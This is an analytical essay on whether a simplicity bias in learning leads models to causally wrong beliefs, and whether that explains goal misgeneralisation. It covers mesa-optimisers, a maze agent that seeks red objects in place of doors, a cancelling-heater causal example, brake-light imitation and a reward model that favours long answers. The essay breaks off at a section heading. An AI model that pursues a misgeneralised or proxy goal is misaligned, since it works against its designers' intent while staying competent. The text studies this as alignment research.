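# Does a preference for short descriptions make learned models causally wrong, and does that explain goal misgeneralisation?

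## Description length, causal models and misgeneralised goals

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, even though its designers rewarded the right one throughout training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a toy example in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. An agent (a program that acts in some environment) learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Its designers then move it to mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. The agent may go to the doors or, just as reliably, to the red objects.

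A preference for short models could explain such behaviour without the assumption that the agent has a goal of its own, "reach red things", and plans how to achieve it. Many different models fit any finite set of training data, and the learning procedure has to select one. If it favours models that take few bits to write down, it can select a short model that is wrong about what causes what, as long as that model did as well in training as the right one. Judging this explanation requires knowing what "short", "wrong about causes" and "goal" mean.

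### Counting the bits

The description length of an object is the number of bits it takes to write it down in a given language. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the idea with sequences of 10,000 bits. One consists of 2,500 repetitions of 0001, which a one-line program with a loop can print. Another records the tosses of a fair coin. With extremely high probability, the shortest program that prints the tosses contains all of them, so it is about as long as the sequence. A third sequence has roughly four times as many 0s as 1s. This imbalance makes it more compressible than the coin tosses, but it is less compressible than the repeated block because no rule fixes the next symbol.

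The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence and then halts. No program can find that shortest program for every sequence, so applied researchers use narrower languages in which they can compute the lengths.

Models of real data seldom reproduce the data exactly, and a fair count has to include the errors. A two-part code does this. It first spells out the model and then spells out the data with the model's help, for a total of

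L(model) + L(data given model).

The minimum description length (MDL) principle picks the model with the smallest total of two terms, the number of bits needed to describe the model and the number needed to describe the data using the model. For a model that gives probabilities, the second term is −log₂ P(data | model), so the less probable an outcome is under the model, the more bits it takes to describe.

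A binary sequence in which one symbol in five is a 1 could be modelled as a fair coin or as a biased coin that gives a 1 with probability 1/5. The fair-coin model might take 2 bits to write down, and the biased-coin model might take 10 because it includes a number. Each symbol takes 1 bit to encode with the fair-coin model. With the biased-coin model, each 1 takes 2.32 bits and each 0 takes 0.32, an average of 0.72 bits per symbol.

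| Model | Total for 20 symbols | Total for 100 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 2 + 20 = 22 bits | 2 + 100 = 102 bits |
| Biased coin | 10 + 14.4 = 24.4 bits | 10 + 72.2 = 82.2 bits |

With 20 symbols, the cruder model gives the shorter total description, although it fits the data worse. The biased-coin model takes 8 more bits to specify but saves about 0.28 bits per symbol, so the crossover comes at about 29 symbols.

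Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the same trade-off for a learner with N training examples. Their idealised learner chooses the model that minimises L(model) + N × D, where D is the average number of bits per example that the model wastes compared with the true distribution. For a short model and a long one, the crossover therefore lies at

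N = (L_long − L_short) / (D_short − D_long).

The denominator matters most, because it is zero when the two models fit equally well. In that case, adding more examples of the same kind does not change the short model's lead, so the crossover never happens.

The same preference has a Bayesian form. A simplicity prior gives a model of L bits a weight of 2^−L before any data come in. Multiplying by the probability that the model assigns to the data gives

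2^−L(model) × P(data | model) = 2^−[L(model) + L(data given model)],

so the model with the shortest two-part code is also the most probable one. When two models fit equally well, the data term cancels and only the prior is left. A model that is 10 bits shorter then gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of its rival, and 20 bits make the ratio more than a million.

Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves a matching result for two-part codes. But the constant can be larger than the difference in length between two particular models, and Sterkenburg (2026) warns in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for any given sequence, changing the language can change the length of the shortest program by any amount.

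Training an ordinary neural network adjusts its parameters step by step to reduce its errors. Nobody builds in a simplicity prior, so the claim that training behaves as if it favoured short descriptions is empirical. Researchers call the observed tendency towards simple functions "simplicity bias".

### Predicting and intervening

A model can predict perfectly and still be wrong about causes. Suppose that in some town it rains on three days in ten, and that people open umbrellas and the pavement is wet on exactly those days. Anyone who sees open umbrellas can be certain that the pavement is wet. But if the town council picked days by lot and had everybody open an umbrella on them, the pavement would be wet on only about three in ten of those days, the same rate as on any other day.

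Opening the umbrellas by decree is an intervention: someone sets a variable from outside, whatever its usual causes are doing. The notation do(X = x) marks it off from merely observing that X equals x. In the example,

P(wet | umbrellas open) = 1, but P(wet | do(umbrellas = open)) = 0.3.

A causal model predicts both what we will observe and what will happen if we intervene. "Rain wets the pavement" and "umbrellas wet the pavement" fit every day in the town's records equally well, but they predict different results if the council bans umbrellas. Two models are tied when they fit the data equally well but differ elsewhere.

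Trained systems constantly encounter interventions, most of them unintended. Marty and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts photographs into water birds and land birds. In most of the training pictures, water birds appear in front of water. The background is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training without causing it, and a classifier can score well by using the background alone. Someone who photographs a duck on a lawn has in effect set the background independently of the bird, and a classifier that relies on the background mislabels the duck.

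### Misgeneralised goals and internal optimisers

It is natural to speak of goals when a system acts, but it would be odd to say that a classifier pursued something when it mislabelled a duck. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as what happens when an agent in a changed environment earns little reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward".

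"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" makes "appears to optimize" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward function. The path's probability under this explanation is an average, over many candidate reward functions, of the probability that an agent pursuing each one would take that path. The second is that the agent is following a fixed rule of behaviour that optimises nothing, and here the average is taken over such rules. If the path is more probable under the first explanation but reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

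*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) widens the definition to any learning system. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the new setting, the system is capable of the intended task (it either does the task already or would need only a little further tuning), its behaviour does not fit the intended goal, and its behaviour fits some other goal. The definition "does not require that the model has an internal representation of a goal".

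Both definitions exclude two related failures. The first is a loss of capability, as when an agent gets stuck in a corner or moves at random, because the agent is then not competently pursuing any goal. The second is faithful pursuit of a badly chosen reward, because the fault is in the designers' specification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the designers specify the goal perfectly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to distinguish incompetence from misdirection. If a system plans using a good model of the world but a skewed estimate of what is rewarding, improving its model of the world only makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

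A mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below") is a trained network that is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure for neural networks, is an optimiser in this sense because it searches through parameter settings for those with low error. The objective that a mesa-optimiser uses in its own search is called its mesa-objective.

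On this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching, not the cap. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective, which the system uses in its search, from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, though only the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap.

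People nonetheless tend to explain misgeneralised goals by mesa-optimisers, partly because Hubinger and colleagues described the danger early and in those terms. They described a mesa-optimiser whose capabilities carry over to new conditions but whose objective does not, and used the red doors to illustrate this. Another reason is that a system that coherently pursues a target looks as if it represents the target and uses that representation to guide its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search gives enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or even sufficient for this.

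A search procedure with an objective can take fewer bits to describe than a table of the right action for every situation. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists compression among the pressures that make mesa-optimisers likely, though whether it favours optimisers is disputed. The post *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* attributes to Hubinger the view that the most important catastrophic behaviour would come from misaligned objectives.

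Mesa-optimisation and goal misgeneralisation are still different ideas. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a follow-up to the 2019 paper, treats giving a mesa-optimiser the right objective as only one part of the wider problem of keeping behaviour as intended when conditions change. Shah and colleagues hold that goal misgeneralisation can occur without explicit search, and the post *malign generalization without internal search* argues the same. Shah and colleagues also call mesa-optimisation a type of goal misgeneralisation. This is slightly imprecise, because Hubinger and colleagues allow for mesa-optimisers whose objective agrees with the intended one everywhere.

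### The argument from short models

The explanation that does without an internal optimiser has three premises.

1. Among models that fit the training data equally well, the learner prefers the shorter.
2. Training leaves the true model and a wrong one tied.
3. The wrong model is the shorter of the two in the learner's own terms.

It follows that the learner ends up with the wrong model, and that outside training the system acts competently on it.

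A simplicity prior can give an agent the wrong goal without making it less competent. In the red-door example, suppose, with invented figures, that finding a way through a maze takes 5,000 bits of program, a test for "red" takes 20 bits and a test for "door" takes 60. The two programs are then 5,020 and 5,060 bits long. A simplicity prior favours the red-seeking program by 2⁴⁰, about a trillion to one, and training gives no evidence against it. Both programs share the 5,000 bits that do the navigating, which work as well in a maze with blue doors as in any other, so the red-seeking agent still navigates well but towards the wrong target. Langosco and colleagues name varied training as a precondition of goal misgeneralisation, because an agent trained on too little variety tends to memorise sequences of moves and has no robust skill to carry over.

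The argument is valid, so the dispute is over its premises. The first premise describes at best a tendency. Shah and colleagues point out that which of two tied models training produces depends on the learner's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random starting parameters. A preference for short descriptions is also only one possible bias. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn stand-ins for the intended goal that rest on simpler features, but also stand-ins that are denser, meaning that they give feedback more often. Their example is evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but produced people who care about food and love. People eat far more often than they have children, so frequency could explain their attachment to food without any appeal to description length. The premise is also harder to apply to agents,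 because "fit" for them means reward collected, while the two-part code counts bits. Until someone specifies how to convert reward into bits, the code applies to agents only by analogy.

In principle, a few more training examples could break the tie in the second premise. If the red-seeking program needs 8 extra bits for every maze with a blue door, five such mazes cancel its 40-bit lead and a sixth puts the door-seeking program ahead. In practice, it is hard to know which mazes to add. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. "Book a restaurant" and "book what Alice prefers" fit its training equally well, and few designers would have thought to include a pandemic. Many conditions stay constant throughout any training run, and each can leave two goals fitting the data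 equally well.

The third premise looks plausible for red doors, since colour is present in every pixel and being a door is not, but it still needs to be measured. The causal model can also be the shorter one. Marty and colleagues describe models that exploit every cue in the data, including faint signs of where a picture was taken. Such a model can be longer than the causal one, in which case a preference for short descriptions favours the causal model. The premise also risks being circular. Sterkenburg notes that any predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, so whatever model a network learns counts as "simple" under some measure. The premise therefore has content only if length is measured independently of what the network learned.

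None of the three premises refers to search or a represented objective. They are equally compatible with a mesa-optimiser whose objective is "red" and with a set of reflexes that turn an agent towards red things. A successful argument from short models would therefore show that the behaviour doesn't require an internal optimiser, but not whether a given system contains one. Anyone who claims to have found a case of the mechanism therefore has to answer four questions.

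1. Did the training data leave the models tied, or did they contain evidence against the wrong one?
2. Which model was shorter, and by what measure?
3. Which model did the system learn, judging by situations in which the two disagree?
4. Does the behaviour require an internal optimiser, or would a system without one behave in the same way?

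## Two causal graphs that fit the same data

A system with three variables is small enough for a reader to check by hand whether two models are tied, which of them is shorter and where their predictions part. Take a heated room. X is the outdoor temperature, Y the heater's output and Z the room's temperature, each measured from its own average in arbitrary units. The heater has its sensor outside the house and works harder when the weather turns cold. Warmth reaches the room both from the heater and from outdoors. In truth,

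Y = −X + e₁

Z = Y + X + e₂.

The terms e₁ and e₂ cover everything else that affects the heater and the room, such as a sticking valve or an open window. X, e₁ and e₂ are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1.

This heater offsets the weather exactly. When the outdoor temperature falls by one degree, the room loses one degree directly and gains one through the heater. Substituting the first equation into the second cancels X and leaves Z = e₁ + e₂. The outdoor and room temperatures are therefore uncorrelated, although the weather affects the room along two paths.

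Anyone who records the three variables for long enough will find variances of 1, 2 and 2 for X, Y and Z, and covariances of −1 between X and Y, 1 between Y and Z, and 0 between X and Z. If the variables are normally distributed with known averages, these six numbers determine the joint distribution. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) gives general formulas for three-variable systems of this kind, and the heater is the case with coefficients −1, 1 and 1.

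A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. The true graph here has three arrows: X → Y, X → Z and Y → Z. Now consider the graph X → Y ← Z, in which the weather and the room's temperature both drive the heater, and the heater warms nothing. Give X a variance of 1 and Z a variance of 2, make them independent, and let

Y = −X + Z/2 + noise of variance 1/2.

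The variance of Y is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2, its covariance with X is −1 and its covariance with Z is 1. All six variances and covariances are the same as before, so the two graphs fit the data equally well.

The wrong graph is also the shorter one. It needs two coefficients and three variances, whereas the true graph needs three of each. N observations determine a parameter only to within about 1/√N, so there is no use in recording it more precisely, and each parameter takes about log₂ √N = (1/2) log₂ N bits. Leaving one out saves 5 bits at N = 1,024 and 10 bits at about a million. In a finite sample, X and Z will have some small chance correlation, but fitting it with the sixth parameter shortens the description of the data by only about 0.72 bits on average, whatever the sample size. At N = 1,024, fewer than one sample in a hundred has a chance correlation strong enough to offset the 5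 bits. More data only widens the gap, so the true graph never becomes the shorter description.

The two graphs disagree once somebody intervenes.

| Situation | True graph | Wrong graph |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of Z when Y happens to be 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of Z under do(Y = 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Mean of Y under do(Z = 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of Z under do(X = 2) | 0 | 0 |

When the heater's output happens to be 2, the day is probably cold, and the cold offsets some of the heating. But if somebody sets the dial to 2 by hand, the weather is no colder than usual, and the room warms by the full 2. In the wrong graph, the dial has no effect on the room. A control program that used this graph to plan would leave the heater off in a cold room, even though it would have predicted all the past readings as well as any model could.

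The idealised learner in this example picks the wrong graph only because it minimises the two-part code. It learns a set of regression equations, which contain no internal optimiser.

### How rare is cancellation?

The obvious objection is that no real system cancels so exactly. Researchers who infer causal graphs from observations usually adopt the faithfulness assumption, which says that variables are independent only where missing arrows make them so, and never because effects along different paths cancel. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, summarises this as "no causation without correlation". For a similar triangle of variables, *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for cancellation as c = −ab, where c is the effect along one path and ab is the association along the other.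 The values of a, b and c that satisfy this equation form a surface in three-dimensional space. Because a surface has no volume, any smooth probability distribution over the possible strengths gives exact cancellation a probability of zero.

Preferring the graph with the fewest arrows, a rule known as frugality, is safe if faithfulness holds. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, compare it with a weaker rule, minimality, which rejects a graph only if it would still fit the data with some of its arrows deleted. In the heater's case, frugality selects the wrong graph because it has two arrows and the correct graph has three. Minimality accepts both, because deleting any arrow from either graph would contradict a dependence in the records. So whether preferring the simpler graph leads to the mistake depends on which formal definition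 of simplicity the learner uses.

An analyst could not detect the mistake from the records. Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, separate violations of faithfulness that an analyst could detect from those that nobody could detect from the probabilities alone. Their undetectable example has the same shape as the heater. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects cancel exactly, the data perfectly match a graph in which pills and thrombosis both affect pregnancy and neither affects the other. Measuring one more variable can expose the cancellation. Marx and colleagues note that some cancelling paths with more than three variables are detectable. If the heater's records included the temperature of the radiator, halfway between heater and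 room, no graph would exactly match their pattern of independences.

The argument from zero probability assumes that nature or an engineer picks the strengths more or less at random. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares cancelling systems to rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the real line is almost certainly irrational, but people come across rational numbers constantly because they don't draw their numbers at random. Her biological example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity varies widely with tides and seasons. Two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the internal salinity steady, so over the normal range it is independent of the salinity outside, despite several causal links between the two. Slugs with badly matched pumps would have died early, so evolution has made the balanced values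 much more likely.

Engineered regulators can hide causes even more thoroughly. Kennaway simulated a feedback controller, a device that senses the quantity it controls and corrects any deviation. In thermostat terms, the heater and the room's temperature affect each other directly, but their correlation over 1,000 simulated seconds was 0.002. The correlation between the outside disturbance and the heater's output was −0.999, although the disturbance affects the heater only through the room's temperature. A longer run or different settings would not have made the correlations match the causes. Kennaway adds that a candle near a thermostat will cool the rest of the room, and that someone who didn't know about the thermostat might look for a mechanism by which the furnace detects candles.

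The heater in the worked example never senses the room, though, so it does not work by feedback. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that self-regulating systems should violate faithfulness widely, but he distinguishes these violations from cancelling paths and denies that they are a problem for causal inference, as long as one keeps track of the time scale of each model. In *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (2025), he also says it is a misunderstanding to think that control aims to keep a variable constant. Zhang and Spirtes also discuss a thermostat, in which switching on the furnace now has no effect on the temperature much later, and they find that an analyst could detect this violation. Regulated systems are good evidence against the claim that cancellation is extremely rare, but weaker evidence that learners often face a tie between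 two graphs as perfect as the heater's.

The same problem arises when the cancellation is only approximate, because finite samples cannot distinguish a near-cancellation from an exact one. Suppose the heater is slightly off, so that the room's direct response to the outdoor temperature is 1.1 instead of 1. The true graph then fits better by about 0.0036 bits per observation, and it takes roughly 1,500 observations for the better fit to offset the bits needed to describe its extra parameter. If the response is 1.01, it takes about 250,000. Until then, the learner keeps a graph in which do(Y = 2) leaves the room at its average temperature, when in fact the room would warm by 2. This causal error is as large as it was under exact cancellation, even though the graph fits the data almost as well as the true one.

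Reaching the crossover would still not identify the true graph. A graph with an arrow between every pair of three variables can fit any normal distribution over them, whichever of the six possible orders the arrows follow, so the true graph would tie with five others. Knowledge from outside the correlations, such as the order of the variables, would break the tie. Uhler and colleagues point out that an analyst who knows this order in advance only has to test whether each coefficient is zero, and faithfulness no longer matters.

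Uhler and colleagues studied the share of possible coefficient values that produce near-cancellations, where some correlation that should be visible falls below a small threshold λ. Exact cancellations have zero volume in the space of coefficients, but they found that near-cancellations can fill a surprisingly large share of it, even for sparse graphs with ten variables and λ = 0.01. The share grows with the number of variables and the density of the graph, because there are more surfaces of exact cancellation and they curve more. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) cites a later study that confirmed the result for non-linear models and neural methods. These volumes assume uniformly distributed coefficients, so they don't show how often near-cancellations occur in nature, but they do show that near-cancellations can't be ruled out just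 because exact ones have probability zero.

In some systems, a causal effect can almost disappear from the data without any tuning. *When Dependence Disappears* describes predators whose effect on the growth of their prey changes sign between two phases of an ecological cycle. If the phases last equally long, predators and prey growth look almost independent when the records from both phases are pooled.

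Attempts to repair the faithfulness assumption tend to reintroduce experiments. Soares and colleagues replace it with a less strict principle, that strong effects should not come with weak associations, and use randomised trials on similar problems to estimate how far this principle holds. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) proposes relying on interventions alone.

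### Why the true direction is often shorter

There is also a serious theory on which simplicity favours the true causal direction. The joint distribution of a cause and its effect can be written as P(cause) times P(effect | cause), or as P(effect) times P(cause | effect). In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) argue that the first way usually has simpler parts.

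In their example, X takes the value −1 or 1 with equal probability, like a two-position switch. Y is a continuous reading that follows a bell curve, and the switch moves the centre of the curve from μ − λ to μ + λ. In the true direction, the description consists of a fair coin and a bell curve whose centre shifts. In the reverse direction, one first has to describe a distribution of Y with two humps and then the probability of X = 1 for each value of Y, which is

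1 / (1 + exp(−2λ(y − μ)/σ²)),

where σ is the width of the bell curves. The numbers μ, λ and σ now appear in both parts. Someone who writes the parts separately pays for them twice, and it looks like a coincidence that the probability of X = 1 passes one half exactly midway between the humps. In the true direction there is no coincidence to explain.

The general theory replaces probabilities with shortest-program lengths, that is, with Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The algorithmic Markov condition holds that the shortest joint description of several objects is as long, up to a constant, as the sum of the shortest descriptions of each object given its direct causes. By itself this is not enough to find the direction of an arrow. As *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains, the condition identifies only a class of graphs with the same independences,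 and a further postulate has to separate them: the mechanism that produces the cause and the mechanism that turns it into the effect contain no information about each other. From this it follows, up to a constant, that

K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect | cause)) ≤ K(P(effect)) + K(P(cause | effect)).

The heater violates the postulate of independent mechanisms. Somebody set its response to the weather based on how the room loses heat, so any two of the three coefficients determine the third. A language that can express this relation could describe the true graph with five free parameters, the same number as the wrong graph, plus a few bits for the relation. The wrong graph's lead would then stay at those few bits instead of growing with N. Much of its advantage therefore comes from a code that requires every coefficient to be written out separately. A learner that could detect the tuning would have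 far less reason to prefer the wrong graph, though still no evidence against it.

Practical methods have to approximate K. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) uses MDL to compute a description length for each causal direction between two variables, and infers the direction with the smaller total. It assumes that the pair has no hidden common cause. Such a method can be tested on pairs whose true direction is known, and high accuracy would support the view that short descriptions tend to be causal. But that result would not extend to the heater example, because cancellation needs at least two paths and a pair without a hidden common cause has only one.

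An older argument for simplicity concerns prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, proposed among other schemes a predictor that averages the forecasts of all computable predictors of a binary sequence and shifts weight towards those that do well. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the total loss of such an average, in bits, exceeds that of any member of the pool by at most −log₂ w, where w is the member's starting weight. If the starting weights are 2^−K, the excess over the true predictor is at most K(true) bits. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates such losses to differences in probability, turns this into

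expected sum of (forecast − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(true),

where the sum runs over the whole infinite sequence. If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347, so the expected number of forecasts that miss by 0.1 or more is below 34,700, however long the sequence runs.

This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only the process that generates the data. Both heater graphs imply the same probabilities for every reading, so a predictor can meet the bound while its user has no idea what would happen under do(Y = 2). If somebody occasionally turns the dial, the resulting readings join the sequence and errors on them count towards the total, but the bound still allows the first of those predictions to be badly wrong. Sterkenburg also doubts that the result supports a preference for simplicity even in prediction. The guarantee holds because every computable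 predictor starts with some positive weight. Favouring short programs makes the bound tight for truths with short descriptions, and a different weighting would make it tight for other truths.

### The driver that waits for the brake light

A trained network can make an error like the heater learner's. Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict an expert's action from what the expert sees, then lets the network act. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, noticed that giving such a network more information can make it perform worse. The standard illustration is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts two models that could result from training on images from inside this car: one that looks for pedestrians and brakes for them, and one that brakes only when the brake light is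 on.

The second model can predict the expert's braking accurately on recordings and still fail when it drives the car. In an invented example, a recording has 1,000 frames, the expert brakes in ten separate stretches of 20 frames each, and the light shows whether the expert was braking one frame earlier. A network that copies the light is wrong on the first frame of each stretch and on the first frame after it, so it makes 20 errors and is 98 per cent accurate. When the same network controls the car, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the general pattern, in which an imitator has low error on the expert's recordings but performs poorly once its own actions determine what it sees next.

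*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains that the hazard on the road is a common cause of the braking and the light. The light therefore carries information about whether there is a hazard while the expert drives. When the imitator takes over, its own behaviour sets the light, so the light no longer carries that information.

Whether the two models fit the recordings equally well depends on when the light comes on. In the version that *GABRIL* (2025) uses, the light is on in every frame in which the expert brakes, so the data contain no evidence against the light model. With a delay of one frame, the 20 errors are evidence against a network that relies on the light alone. But the pedestrian model makes errors too, since people brake for many reasons, and a network that uses both cues will predict the expert better than one that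 uses only the road. A learner with no preference for short models could therefore still learn to rely on the light. A lamp in a fixed place on the dashboard is very probably easier to describe than a pedestrian, but the case would be clear evidence for a simplicity preference only if the two models fitted equally well. It does show that training can favour a causally wrong model that then fails in use.

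De Haan and colleagues used two kinds of targeted intervention to find the right model. The imitator can act in the environment, where a model that depends on the light will drive badly, or it can query the expert about chosen situations, such as a dark brake light and a child in the road. Both methods break the correlation between the light and the hazard. They found the confusion in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving, and compared their remedy with existing methods, including DAgger, in which the expert labels the situations that the imitator's own actions lead to.

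Later papers propose easier ways to choose between the two graphs. Pfrommer and colleagues intervene only on the state in which a run begins, which experimenters can usually choose, and use the results to hide misleading inputs from the network. They prove that under certain assumptions their method never hides an input that influences the expert, and they apply it to simulations of a cart that balances a pole and of a robot arm. *GABRIL* uses records of where human drivers looked, rather than interventions, to guide the network towards the parts of the image that mattered to them. These records add information that the images and actions lack.

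A driver that copies the light needs no internal optimiser, since a fixed link from the light to the pedal would produce the same behaviour. It is also a doubtful case of goal misgeneralisation. The driver may still steer competently, but "keep doing whatever the pedal is doing" is hardly a goal, and running into pedestrians looks more like a loss of capability.

The same confusion could arise in reward learning. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices which outputs they prefer, and developers then train another system to score highly on it. Suppose people choose the more accurate of two answers, and the accurate answers in the data are also the longer ones. Then "longer is better" and "more accurate is better" fit the choices equally well. A system trained against a reward model that favoured length would soon produce long, inaccurate answers, breaking the correlation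 between length and accuracy. Under the definitions of Langosco and Shah, the reward model would have misgeneralised but the system trained on it would not, because it would be pursuing the reward it was given.

### Agents that cope with many changes

If a wrong causal model fails only under intervention, an agent that performs well under every intervention should have a correct one. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. If an agent's regret (how far it falls short of the best possible policy) stays within a bound across a large set of shifts in its environment, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. For an optimal agent, the model is exact.

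The idea behind the proof is that the agent's choices reveal its causal model. Somebody sets the heater to 2 and offers the agent a bet on whether the room's temperature will be above or below some level c. An agent that always bets well switches from "above" to "below" at c = 2, which reveals the size of the heater's effect. Enough bets under enough interventions would reveal the other effects. An agent that had learned X → Y ← Z would switch at c = 0 and lose more often than it won for any c between 0 and 2.

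The theorem implies that an agent without a causal model must do badly under some shift in the set, but not that training will produce such a model. It also doesn't identify which shift that will be. An agent that only ever encountered changes in the weather could use the wrong heater graph forever, because the two graphs give the same predictions under do(X = x). The result also depends on what the agent is trying to do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem for agents that can reach many different goals. It also shows that an agent that cares only about the next step can be optimal without learning how its actions change the state of the world.

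An agent can also have a causal model without being an optimiser in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. An observer can recover the model from the agent's choices whether the agent searches through plans or follows a large set of fixed rules. The inference from purposeful-looking behaviour to a model and a goal inside the agent is weaker still because, as *General agents contain world models* points out, one can attribute a world model and a utility function even to a policy that picks its actions at random.

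## Digit classifiers that choose between colour and shape

The heater example assumed that the learner preferred short descriptions. Experiments can test whether training an ordinary neural network also favours the shorter of two tied models, and many of them use small networks or image classifiers.

### Evidence for a simplicity bias

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied networks before any training. Their smallest network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions from inputs to output. They set the network's parameters at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function came up. If all functions had been equally likely, practically none would have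 come up twice, but some came up very often. By extending the observed pattern, they estimated that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

The frequent functions were simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten the list of their 128 outputs. The results agreed with a general bound from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. With a = 1, the bound falls off with complexity exactly as a simplicity prior does.

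Random networks are untrained, so this applies to trained ones only if training selects among the parameter settings that fit the data roughly in proportion to how common they are. Valle Pérez and colleagues explicitly assumed that it does. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) cite a later comparison in which the assumption held to a first approximation. They also trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any given set of 64 training labels without error, so all of these tie on the training data. For each of three target functions, they trained 1,000 networks from different starting parameters. The function learned most often by networks with a strong bias towards simplicity was typically simpler than the target, which is the kind of error that the argument from short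 models requires.

Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias in one type of network by drawing the starting parameters from a wider distribution, which makes simple functions less dominant. These networks tended to learn functions more complex than the target, and they did much worse on new inputs when the target was simple. This happens because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, and a prior of 2^−K exactly cancels that growth. If the prior were only 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 would together be about 1,000 times as probable as functions of complexity 50, although each simple function would still be more probable than each complex one. Mingard and colleagues saw similar patterns with handwritten digits and small photographs, where the systems were too large for them to calculate the probabilities fully. They allow that gradient descent may add other useful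 biases.

The bias can be extreme. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020; a different Shah from the one who wrote on goal misgeneralisation) placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The 0 always came with a car and the 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to label every picture correctly. To find out which half a trained network used, they shuffled the digits among the test pictures, then did the same with the photographs. Shuffling the digits reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made practically no difference. They also tested networks on artificial datasets, where they defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the two classes. The networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less predictive than the complex ones.

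In larger models, a strong simplicity bias can go together with robustness to new conditions, presumably because the simple features are sometimes the reliable ones. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text. They measured the bias by how strongly a model's output responds to gradual changes across an image compared with fine detail. Smoothing the response of the individual units in one CLIP model raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. An older measure, which tracks only how much the output varies overall, hardly changed. They explain that this measure cannot distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. After further training on particular tasks, models with a stronger bias did better on images unlike those they had trained on. Models with a weaker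 bias better resisted direct adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause an error.

### Three cues in one picture

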